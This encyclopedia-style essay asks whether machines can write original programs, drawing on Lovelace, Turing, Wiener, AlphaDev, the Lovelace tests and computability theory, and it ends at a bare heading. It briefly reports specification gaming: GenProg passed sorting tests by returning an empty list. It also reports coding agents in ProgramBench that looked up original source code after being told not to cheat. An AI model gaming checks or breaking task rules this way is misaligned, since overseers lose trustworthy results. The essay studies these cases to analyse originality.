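# Can machines write original programs? Recombination, self-programming and goals of their own

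## What the question asks

Whether machines can write original programs is a question in computer science and the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). Machines already write large numbers of working programs. The dispute is over whether any of these programs is new in a sense that matters, or whether the machine has only rearranged code that people wrote earlier. Such rearranging is usually called recombination, which means making something new from existing parts, and human programmers do a good deal of it too. This dispute is often confused with two related ones. One is about self-programming, in which a running system produces new working procedures for itself and judges whether to keep them. The other is about goals. People set the task for almost every program a machine writes, and it is unclear whether a machine that always works toward someone else's aim could replace humans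 as the dominant intelligence, meaning the kind of agent whose abilities and decisions most determine what happens on Earth.

### Programs, specifications and scores

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can execute. An algorithm is the method that the program carries out, and many different programs can share one. For example, bubble sort is a simple algorithm for putting a list of numbers in ascending order. It goes through the list comparing each pair of neighbours, swaps them if the larger comes first, and repeats until a whole pass makes no swap. Two people can write bubble sort in different programming languages and have hardly a line in common, so a program's text can be new even though its method is decades old.

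A specification states what a program must do. For sorting, a full description takes one sentence: given any finite list of numbers, return a list with the same numbers, each as often as before, in ascending order. The requirement to keep the same numbers matters, though it can look pedantic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, has the standard example of what happens when it is left out.

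Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them, on a sorting program with a bug. They specified the repair only through tests, which checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This program passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Better tests would have caught this, but Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProgramBench*, a test of whether AI can rebuild existing software, that any test suite checks finitely many inputs and so covers less than the full specification.

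A scoring function, called a fitness function in evolutionary work, is an automatic procedure that rates candidate programs. It can be as crude as GenProg's count of tests passed. Stimpson (2011), in *Evolving a New Feature for a Working Program*, built a finer one for sorting. It runs the candidate on a shuffled list of the numbers from 1 to *n* and calculates two sums from the result. *F* is the sum, over all positions, of the absolute difference between the number there and the number that belongs there. *R* is the same sum measured against the list in descending order. The score is (*R* − *F*)/(*R* + *F*), which is 1 for a perfectly sorted list and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. If a program leaves the list as 2, 1, 3, then *F* is 2, *R* is 4, and the score is 1/3. This partial credit lets a search select slightly better programs long before any candidate works.

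A sorting program could also arise without anyone asking for one. Some researchers run digital evolution with no scoring function. Small programs compete for processor time and storage, and those that copy themselves persist. A sorting routine could spread in such a population if sorting helped the programs containing it make copies.

### How a language model comes to write code

Most machine-written code now comes from language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, word fragment or symbol), and training adjusts its numerical parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Code is text, so the same training works on it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that learned from code in 370 programming languages, including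 about 600 billion tokens of whole software projects. Given a description of a sorting function, such a model produces a probable continuation, one token at a time. Training on prediction favours code that resembles what people write, but that code may not run. Developers therefore add training by reward, in which the model writes attempts, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), explains that execution gives the most faithful reward for this task because a program's correctness depends on its behaviour.

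A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and revise its code over many steps. Asked for a sorting program, it can write one, try it on a few lists, notice that repeated numbers vanish, and fix that. The agent's final text therefore depends on the results of its commands as well as on what the model learned in training. Training with a reward can increase the number of steps. In the Qwen Team's training for software engineering, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an agent on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The reward was the fraction of target checks passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke any tested behaviour that was supposed to stay intact. People wrote that reward, which is a scoring function in the same sense as Stimpson's.

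### Three strengths of "from scratch"

The claim that a machine wrote a program "from scratch" can mean three different things. The weakest is that the machine had no existing code at hand. ProgramBench imposes this condition. An agent receives a program that it can run but cannot read, along with the documentation, and must write source code that reproduces the behaviour, without internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed four models internet access and merely told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20 and 36 percent of tasks for three of the four, mostly for looking up the original source. The judges often disagreed with one another, so these rates are rough. Even without internet access, a model may still have seen the original code in training, because the programs in ProgramBench are open-source projects, many of them famous.

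A stronger condition is that the programmer, human or machine, has not learned from human code. AlphaDev, a system from the AI company DeepMind, comes close to meeting it. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treat writing a sorting routine as a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one low-level processor instruction per move. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is. AlphaDev learned from its own games, and its routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark. Human programmers do not meet this condition. Introductory computer science classes commonly teach sorting, so someone who writes bubble sort without looking it up has almost certainly seen it before.

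The strongest condition rules out any language or basic operations that humans designed. AlphaDev fails it because engineers designed the processor's instructions. *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017) also fails it. Its system evolved programs from random strings, with no human code to copy, but the researchers had picked its language of eight instructions to keep the search small. The effect of such choices can sometimes be measured. Stimpson gave his programs a ready-made operation that compares two numbers in the list and swaps them if they are out of order. In the easiest version of the task, about one random program in 900 sorted correctly before any evolution. With ten variables instead of two, about one in 49,000 did. Because his programs could only swap numbers, never delete them, they could not produce an empty list the way GenProg did.

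Human programmers also fail this condition, because they write in languages and for processors that other people designed. They meet only the weakest of the three conditions. Anyone who says a machine can't be original because it learned from human code or used a human language needs to explain why the same fact doesn't count against people.

### What "automatic programming" has meant

People have said that machines write programs for about as long as programs have existed. In the 1940s, "automatic programming" could mean that a programmer entered a short code such as CLA and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. By 1954, according to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), the phrase covered various aids, such as fetching ready-made subroutines from a library. Some promoters said their systems had "almost human abilities" to understand the user. Working programmers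 concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming, because they regarded their work as a creative art and the systems they had tried slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten.

Backus led the IBM team that set out to show otherwise. FORTRAN let a scientist write something close to algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine instructions. The team predicted in 1954 that the system might apply lengthy techniques that a human coder would have "neither the time nor inclination to derive or apply", and Backus later judged the prediction true. By the standards of the day this was a machine writing programs, but today almost everyone would call the FORTRAN text the program and the compiler a tool.

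The meaning of "automatic programming" has recently changed again. In early 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, used the phrase for writing software with AI under continuous human direction. He contrasts it with "vibe coding", where the user describes what they want in general terms and accepts whatever the model produces.

Compilers seem to fit the view that the phrase has only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than people were used to, with English as the latest example. Someone who writes bubble sort in FORTRAN gets bubble sort in machine code, because the method was already in the input. AlphaDev fits this view less well, because its input was a set of instructions, some test lists and a reward, with no sorting method. A request to a language model can fall anywhere between those two cases, depending on how much of the method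 the user spells out.

### Three questions in one

The original question therefore needs dividing. Is the program new? Does the newness belong to the machine? And whose goal does the program serve?

Novelty is difference from everything in a stated reference set, such as a model's training data or all published work, and the word has no definite meaning without one. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers was new relative to the human benchmarks that Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with. They also reported a brute-force proof that no shorter program exists. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter routines, one of 14 instructions that uses a loop and one of 15 with no loops or branches. The DeepMind search had covered only a subset of the processor's instructions, so it could miss shorter programs that used others. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version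 that was faster than AlphaDev's routine, which took between 6 and 29 percent longer in his benchmarks. He claimed no originality for his version because it was "very likely to have been written before". AlphaDev's routine may well have been new, but it was neither the shortest nor the fastest.

Whether a program counts as original also depends on the level at which it is compared with earlier programs. antirez says that Redis was at first a sum of basic data structures and networking code that any competent system programmer could have written, and that its value lay in the ideas. There was little new in it at the level of individual routines.

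An original program must be new, and the credit for it must belong to its producer rather than to copying, chance or another's instructions. A compiler can emit machine code that no one has ever written, but the credit goes to the programmer who supplied the method and the people who wrote the translation rules. AlphaDev has a stronger claim to originality. The usual routine for sorting three numbers includes a step that computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already guaranteed that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. Nobody had put that shortcut into AlphaDev, although people had supplied everything the system needed to find it. The human share is larger still with language models, and antirez claims all the credit: "The code I generate in this way is mine." He argues that the person supplies the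 design and the steering, and that the training data was a collective human product. If he is right, a machine can write a new program whose originality is entirely human.

Goal autonomy is the degree to which a system's aims come from the system and not from its designers or users. It is separate from both surprise and novelty. AlphaDev's routine served DeepMind's aim of faster sorting, however much credit the system deserves for the shortcut. No one told GenProg to produce a program that returned an empty list, and no one wanted one. The program met the researchers' scoring criteria but defeated their purpose, which does not amount to serving a purpose of GenProg's own. In a population of self-copying programs with no scoring function, the routine that spreads might only copy a block of memory. Programmers have written routines that do this since the first computers, but nobody would have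 set this one as a task.

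## The claim that machines only do what they are told

In 1843, before any working computer existed, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known reason for denying a machine credit for what it writes. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, and she published the translation with seven notes of her own. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote in Note G. She said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate one.

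Lovelace thought the machine could produce results that were new to everyone, as long as the method came from people. In Note F she points out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that people knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the Moon, where astronomers' published values for about 295 coefficients agreed exactly in only 101 cases. She also imagined inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and letting the engine deduce numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from this.

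Note G ends with a table of operations for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas. Popular accounts call it the first computer program. One division in the printed table is the wrong way round, so an engine that followed it would have given a wrong answer instead of the one Lovelace wanted, much as GenProg did with its empty list.

### The argument in three premises

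People who cite Lovelace today usually want a broader conclusion than hers, and it takes three premises to reach it:

1. A machine only follows its instructions.
2. Humans wrote the instructions.
3. Whatever follows from instructions originates with the person who wrote them.

If all three are true, nothing that a machine produces originates with the machine.

Premise 1 is nearly right. Barring faults, a processor executes the instructions in its memory. But those instructions alone rarely determine the output. The program a coding agent writes also depends on the results of the commands it runs, and many systems draw random numbers. A defender of the argument can amend the premise to include inputs and random draws. The random draws don't weaken the argument, since nobody earns credit for chance. The inputs are harder for the defender to explain, because nobody wrote them as instructions.

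Whether premise 2 is true depends on what counts as an instruction. Suppose a language model writes a sorting program. Its engineers wrote the code that trains and runs the network, but they did not write the network's parameters, which were set during training. If the parameters are instructions, premise 2 is false. If only the engineers' code counts, premise 2 is true, but that code contains nothing about sorting. Under premise 3, the engineers would then get credit for every program the model ever writes, including programs in languages they can't read.

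Much of the model's knowledge of sorting came from the people who wrote its training text, and a defender of the claim might point this out. But those people gave the model no orders, so the objection is that the model copied them. A machine could do that whether or not it only does what it is told.

Premise 3 has the least support of the three. The theorems of geometry follow from a short list of axioms, but working them out can be hard, and mathematicians credit a theorem to the person who proves it, not to whoever wrote down the axioms. The mathematical limits on how much information a program can output don't settle who deserves the credit. Premise 3 holds for a compiler, because the programmer has already supplied the method. Lovelace set the same condition, that we know how to order the machine to do the task. AlphaDev's engineers did not know how to sort three numbers in 17 instructions,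 so they could not have ordered it to do so.

### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing named the objection "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first pointed out that Lovelace had described the machines she knew, and that her lack of evidence that they could originate anything did not show that they could not. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could too, with a suitable program, but this argument leaves open whether any digital machine can.

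He then considered a variant of the claim, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be sure that their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This applies premise 3 to people. If consequences belong to whoever supplied the starting point, then much of people's work belongs to their teachers.

Turing's most quoted reply is to a third version of the claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated carelessly. He might assume that the voltage at two points was the same, forget the assumption, and be startled by the result. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

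This reply is weak because surprise depends on the observer, and a more careful engineer would have expected the voltage. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise was due to a creative act on his part and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. His answer prevents critics from using the point against machines alone, but it does not make surprise a sign of originality in any of the three.

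A geometry proof shows the difficulty. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) discussed it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he conceded that programs had so far produced little really original thought. The proof shows that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. It compares triangle ABC with the same triangle read in the other order, ACB. Side AB equals side AC, side AC equals side AB, and the angle at A is common to both. The two readings are therefore congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. The proof needs no extra lines, and it can easily surprise someone who learned Euclid's longer one, but not someone who has read Pappus of Alexandria, who gave it some sixteen centuries before there were computers.

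Turing gave a better reply at the end of the essay. He estimated that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take about sixty people fifty years. He thought it might be quicker to write a program for a child's mind, with little built in, and then educate it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. Because rewards and punishments carry very little information, the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success. Training a language model on text and then by reward follows roughly the same plan on a much larger scale.

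To learn, a machine seems to have to change its own rules, which sounds paradoxical. Turing answered that the rules it changes are more temporary than the ones that govern the changes. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do seem strange.

The claim that the teacher did not write the pupil machine's working rules is separate from the claim that the teacher does not know what they are. Only the first counts against premise 2. A teacher could print out the rules and study them until they knew every one, and they still would not have written them.

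### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He discussed a program that had beaten its programmer, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

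Wiener's evidence was programs that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also uses past games to find the weights that best fit the games it won, as opposed to those it lost or drew, and then plays with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, these programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. Opponents saw originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted strategy. But people still chose the list of factors, and the programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy there as in the rest of the game.

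Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known program of this kind. It began beating him quite early, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, although the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* cautions that later accounts exaggerated its strength after a single win in a publicized match in 1962. Samuel disagreed with Wiener. He replied that September that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

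Wiener and Samuel had little reason to disagree about the checkers program. Wiener was right that a program can exceed its author's ability, since this one beat Samuel using weights he had not chosen. Samuel's account of the program's intentions also fits checkers well, because he wanted it to win and gave it no other aim.

Samuel's argument fits some of Wiener's other examples badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points, if the rules of victory did not match what the country wanted. Samuel could attribute these outcomes to the programmers' intentions only by counting any consequence of the instructions as a "subsidiary intention", including one that the programmer would have forbidden. GenProg's empty list would then count as a subsidiary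 intention of the researchers, even though it defeated their purpose.

Samuel's argument also rests on a view of people. To disagree with him, he wrote, is to believe in magic or else to believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Plenty of philosophers would reject that choice. They hold that human actions have ordinary physical causes and that people have wills all the same. If they are right, the mechanical nature of a program can't by itself show that its intentions belong to someone else, though it doesn't show that the program has any either. (Where human goals come from is a further question.)

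Neither man seems to have persuaded the other. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments from 1981, after Wiener's death, he described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid". Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* also faults Wiener for the opposite mistake of thinking, in 1952, that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel says Wiener had taken the difficult for the impossible.

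### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a standard that a machine could in principle meet. They were dissatisfied with Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, because it rewarded programmers for tricks. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

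- It produces some output.
- The output is no fluke of the hardware, and comes from processes that the system can repeat.
- The system's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it.

The second condition excludes the malfunctions that Samuel had set aside. The third is harder to meet than merely surprising the designer, who can investigate the result. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, says that what matters is whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. Turing's voltages would fail, since he could soon have found his mistake. A small program he ran on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-digit number with another, would fail too. He defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, but as its author he could have explained every reply.

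A common criticism of the test is that nothing can pass it. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the argument that anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, explain its output. On this view, a system that learns would fail too, because its designer could work out which data led to the result.

Suppose a language model writes a sorting program. It has produced an output, and it can repeat the process because its makers have kept the parameters and can run the same request again. Whether it meets the third condition, that its makers cannot explain the output, depends on what counts as an explanation. The makers could record every multiplication and addition that led to each token. If that record is an explanation, the model fails, and so will any other digital computer. But the record would not show why the model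 used one sorting method rather than another, or which training examples it learned that method from. If an explanation has to cover those things, the model usually passes, because its makers usually can't give one.

But the model passes too easily. Its makers would be no better at tracing how it came to write bubble sort, perhaps line for line from a textbook, or a program that didn't work. So the model passes whether its algorithm is new, copied or broken. You On AI's *The Lovelace Test* relays a similar point from the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who notes that the maker of a roulette wheel can't predict its results, yet nobody calls the wheel creative.

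The test result can also change even if the program doesn't. If the makers invented a better tracing tool, a program that had passed the test would no longer pass. If a company lost its training records, its model would count as more original than before. People don't judge human programmers this way. A programmer who can explain exactly how she arrived at a new algorithm has a better claim to it, because her explanation helps rule out copying and luck. AlphaDev's shortcut is easy to explain once someone has seen it, but that does not make the engineers its inventors.

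If the machine's makers can't explain how the program came about, they probably didn't supply its method. That is some evidence, though weak, that the machine did. The method could also have come from chance or from whoever wrote the code the model learned from. Bringsjord seems to have had such alternatives in mind. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he says that a novel of the right sort would convince him, as long as nothing in it had been stored beforehand. That condition concerns where the material came from, which the designer's ignorance can't establish.

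### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl dropped the condition about explanation. In his version, a human evaluator names a type of artifact, such as a story, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The system must produce an artifact of that type that meets every constraint to the evaluator's satisfaction. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls for a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The result only has to be as good as an unskilled person could manage, and a referee can reject demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

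The test also produces a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the system fails, and the score is the average round of failure across evaluators. If the system fails at rounds four, six and eight with three evaluators, the score is 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, which is slightly off, because the system passed only three, five and seven challenges, and the mean of those is 5.

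Adding constraints also makes it harder for a machine to pass a programming test with a stored program. An evaluator could ask for a sorting program that keeps equal items in their original order, then forbid loops, then limit the memory it may use. If each constraint independently ruled out half of all existing programs, twenty of them would leave about one in a million. In practice, constraints overlap, and many libraries already contain fast sorting programs that keep equal items in order.

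Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass his test, mostly because story generators needed a description of the story's world in advance. Current language models routinely handle requests like his. This shows that they can meet unusual combinations of demands, which is more than the 2001 test could show. But the evaluator supplies all the demands, and nobody compares the result with earlier work, so a model could score high with a program that someone else wrote first.

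### A teacher and a pupil

Suppose a teacher has taught a pupil bubble sort and a few other methods, and the pupil hands in a program that is faster than any of them. The pupil may have invented the method, copied it from an older sibling or hit on it by accident, and the teacher would be equally puzzled in each case. A sensible teacher would search for a source and then ask the pupil why it is safe to leave out a certain comparison, or what happens if two numbers are equal. Turing described this kind of oral examination as a way to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he imagined a machine answering questions about its own sonnet.

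If a pupil's answers are good and nobody finds a source they were copied from, most people would credit the pupil, even though the teacher set the exercise, chose the textbooks and marked every earlier attempt. Someone could argue that a machine is different because the pupil is conscious or could have refused to do the homework. Those may be real differences, but they do not follow from the fact that the machine had instructions.

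In practice, a teacher has some hope of finding the program a pupil copied, because the pupil has read relatively few. A language model has learned from far more code than any teacher could read, so failing to find a source is much weaker evidence that the model's program is original.

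## What the theory of computation rules out

A mathematical theorem is the counterpart to Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Critics of AI have also used other theorems about what computers cannot do to argue that machine originality is limited. The theorems are not in doubt, so the dispute is over what follows from them.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses more or less verbatim. Fewer than one text in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than texts.

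The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof. A Python program that consists of a LISP interpreter followed by a LISP program prints whatever the LISP program prints. Switching from LISP to Python therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter.

The bound on output follows in much the same way. Suppose that program *p*, given input *x*, outputs *y*. One way to print *y* is to write down *p* and *x* and add a fixed instruction to run the first on the second. The shortest program for *y* can't be longer than that, so

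*K*(*y*) ≤ length of *p* + length of *x* + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the fixed instruction and is the same for every *p* and *x*. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a related result in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper from 1984. If *x* contains no information about some target, then processing *x* will not produce any, and adding random choices doesn't help on average. "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" he wrote.

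The bound is very loose for language models. A program of 10,000 characters takes up about 10,000 bytes, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest models contain terabytes, or trillions of bytes, of information. For a model that size, the bound rules out no program that a person could write in a lifetime.

### Listing every program

A tiny program can output things far more complex than itself if it keeps running. A few lines of code can print every string of zeros and ones in order of length, starting with 0, 1, 00 and 01. The list will eventually contain every program that anyone has written or will write, including AlphaDev's sorting routine.

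This doesn't break the bound, because although the list as a whole is simple, picking one program out of it requires giving its position, which takes about as many bits as the program itself. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) includes the number of steps a system has run in the description of its current state, so the step count supplies the missing bits. The paper points out that a trivial system that prints all strings in order reaches states of ever higher Kolmogorov complexity.

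So the bound does not stop a machine from producing new programs. Nobody would call the listing program original, though, because it prints the useless strings along with the good ones. The difficulty is telling them apart. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. Even so, a 100-bit program is short, with only about 33 instructions in the eight-instruction language that Becker and Gottschlich used.

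### Levin's universal search

Testing the programs one after another is slow and, worse, the search gets stuck on the first program that never stops. In the 1970s Levin found a way around this, which Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, every program shorter than *i* bits runs for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, where *l* is its length, so each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. The search checks whatever the programs output and stops at the first correct answer. It therefore suits problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number.

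Levin's search is nearly as good as the best possible method, in a peculiar sense. If some program of length *l* solves the problem in *T* steps, the search needs roughly 2^*l* × *T* steps, even though that program isn't known in advance. On a computer running a billion steps a second, the search would take about 13 days if the solver is 40 bits long and runs in a thousand steps, and 4 × 10^16 years if the solver is just as fast but 100 bits long.

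Learning can shrink that factor. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, observed that past experience lets a solver write useful programs more briefly, for instance by reusing components. Building on this in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove that the greatest possible speed-up, measured in doublings, equals the number of bits of information that the training data shares with the solution. If earlier programs supplied 60 of the 100 bits, the search time would fall from 4 × 10^16 years to 13 days. On this account, human code can save a great deal of time, but a search with unlimited time would find the solution without it.

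Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer quoted in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), makes a different objection to automatic search, citing David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorems. These show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But almost all possible scoring functions are patternless tables of numbers, on which no method could do better than guessing. Stimpson's score for sorting has a pattern, since a nearly sorted list scores better than a jumbled one, and evolutionary search depends on such patterns. The theorems also apply to human searchers, and people can still write programs.

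Levin's search also shows why Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of originality. Whatever the search finds has a short description, namely "run this search on this problem", even if the search would take longer than the universe has existed. Similarly, any provable theorem that takes one line to state has a proof with a short description, namely "the first proof of this theorem in the list of all proofs". If a short description ruled out originality, no mathematician would ever have found an original proof of such a theorem.

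### What computation can add

But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for the time a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it became superhuman at chess, and its parameters take up megabytes.

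Their alternative starts from an observer with limited computing time. Each program that can predict the data within the time limit is scored by adding its own length to the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given its predictions. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that this observer can extract. The remaining bits in that total measure what still looks random to the observer.

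By this accounting, computation can create information. Assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that a short random seed can be expanded into a long string that looks almost completely random to any observer with a realistic time limit. Randomness is no use to a programmer, so they also looked for new structure. They trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off depending on their own state and that of their two neighbours. Each row had 64 cells and ran for 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result and had little else to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more training and absorbed far more structure, although all three rules are equally short and take equally long to run.

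In another experiment, a program generated the data from a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols would follow which. Part of the table was hidden from the models, and they learned to infer it from the symbols they had seen. The program did not have to infer anything, because it had the whole table. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that a model can only learn procedures that were used to make its training data.

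The evidence for new structure is mostly experimental. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their proof guarantees only very slow growth. The measure also depends on the observer. When the researchers gave a model enough computing power to work through rule 54 step by step, it seems to have found the short rule, and the measured structure suddenly dropped. Epiplexity therefore has the same drawback as the Lovelace Test, because the result can change while the program stays the same. It does explain how people can learn something new from a deterministic machine. They could have worked it out from what they put in, but only with more computation than they had.

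### A machine that builds a more complex one

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a physical version of Samuel's claim in his December 1949 lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another would seem to need a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Living things are an exception, since today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

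Von Neumann imagined machines floating among a large supply of parts. Machine A reads a description and builds whatever it describes, using up the description as it goes. Machine B copies descriptions. Machine C controls the other two. It has B make two copies of the description, has A build the product from one, and attaches the other to the product. If the description is of A, B and C together, they build a copy of themselves with its own description.

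The description can also specify a fourth machine, D, which can be anything. Then A, B and C build a machine consisting of A, B, C and D, which has more parts than its builder. This is compatible with the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because the design for D was in the description from the start.

In von Neumann's account, a new design can get into the description by accident. A random change to the part describing A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the part describing D produces a different D, which later generations inherit. He thought there was a critical size, probably in the millions of parts, below which machines could build only machines simpler than themselves. But he had no exact definition of "complication", which he described as "the potentiality to do things", and he left open whether his machines could evolve to become more efficient. Chaitin (2010),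 in *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, later proved in two simplified models that the fitness of randomly mutating programs would increase.

### Rice's theorem

A machine that writes its own programs also needs to check whether they work. Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits how far the machine can automate this check. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

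No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. The argument adapts the standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces. Given any program M and any input for it, one can write a new program that accepts a list, runs M on that input, discards the result, and then bubble-sorts the list. The new program sorts correctly if M eventually stops, but never returns anything if M runs forever. A perfect checker for sorting programs could therefore be used to determine whether M stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

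A machine checking its own work must therefore rely on a checker that is sometimes wrong, sometimes gives no answer, or handles only certain kinds of program. Human reviewers have the same limitations, and nobody has described how they could avoid them.

Particular programs can be proved correct, even though Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. Bubble sort is an easy example. Swapping two numbers never loses one, so the list keeps the same numbers throughout. The first pass carries the largest number to the end, the second carries the next largest to the place before it, and so on until the list is in order. This argument covers infinitely many lists, which no set of tests could do. A machine can therefore restrict itself to programs that come with a proof, as in the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change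 is worthwhile.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they argue that engineers could build models out of operations already proved to be aligned. Stimpson's sorting programs are a modest example of this approach, because they could only swap numbers and so could never lose one.

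Checking a finished proof is mechanical, unlike finding one. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) contains a proof of Rice's theorem that the proof checker Rocq has accepted. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs too.

### Unbounded novelty

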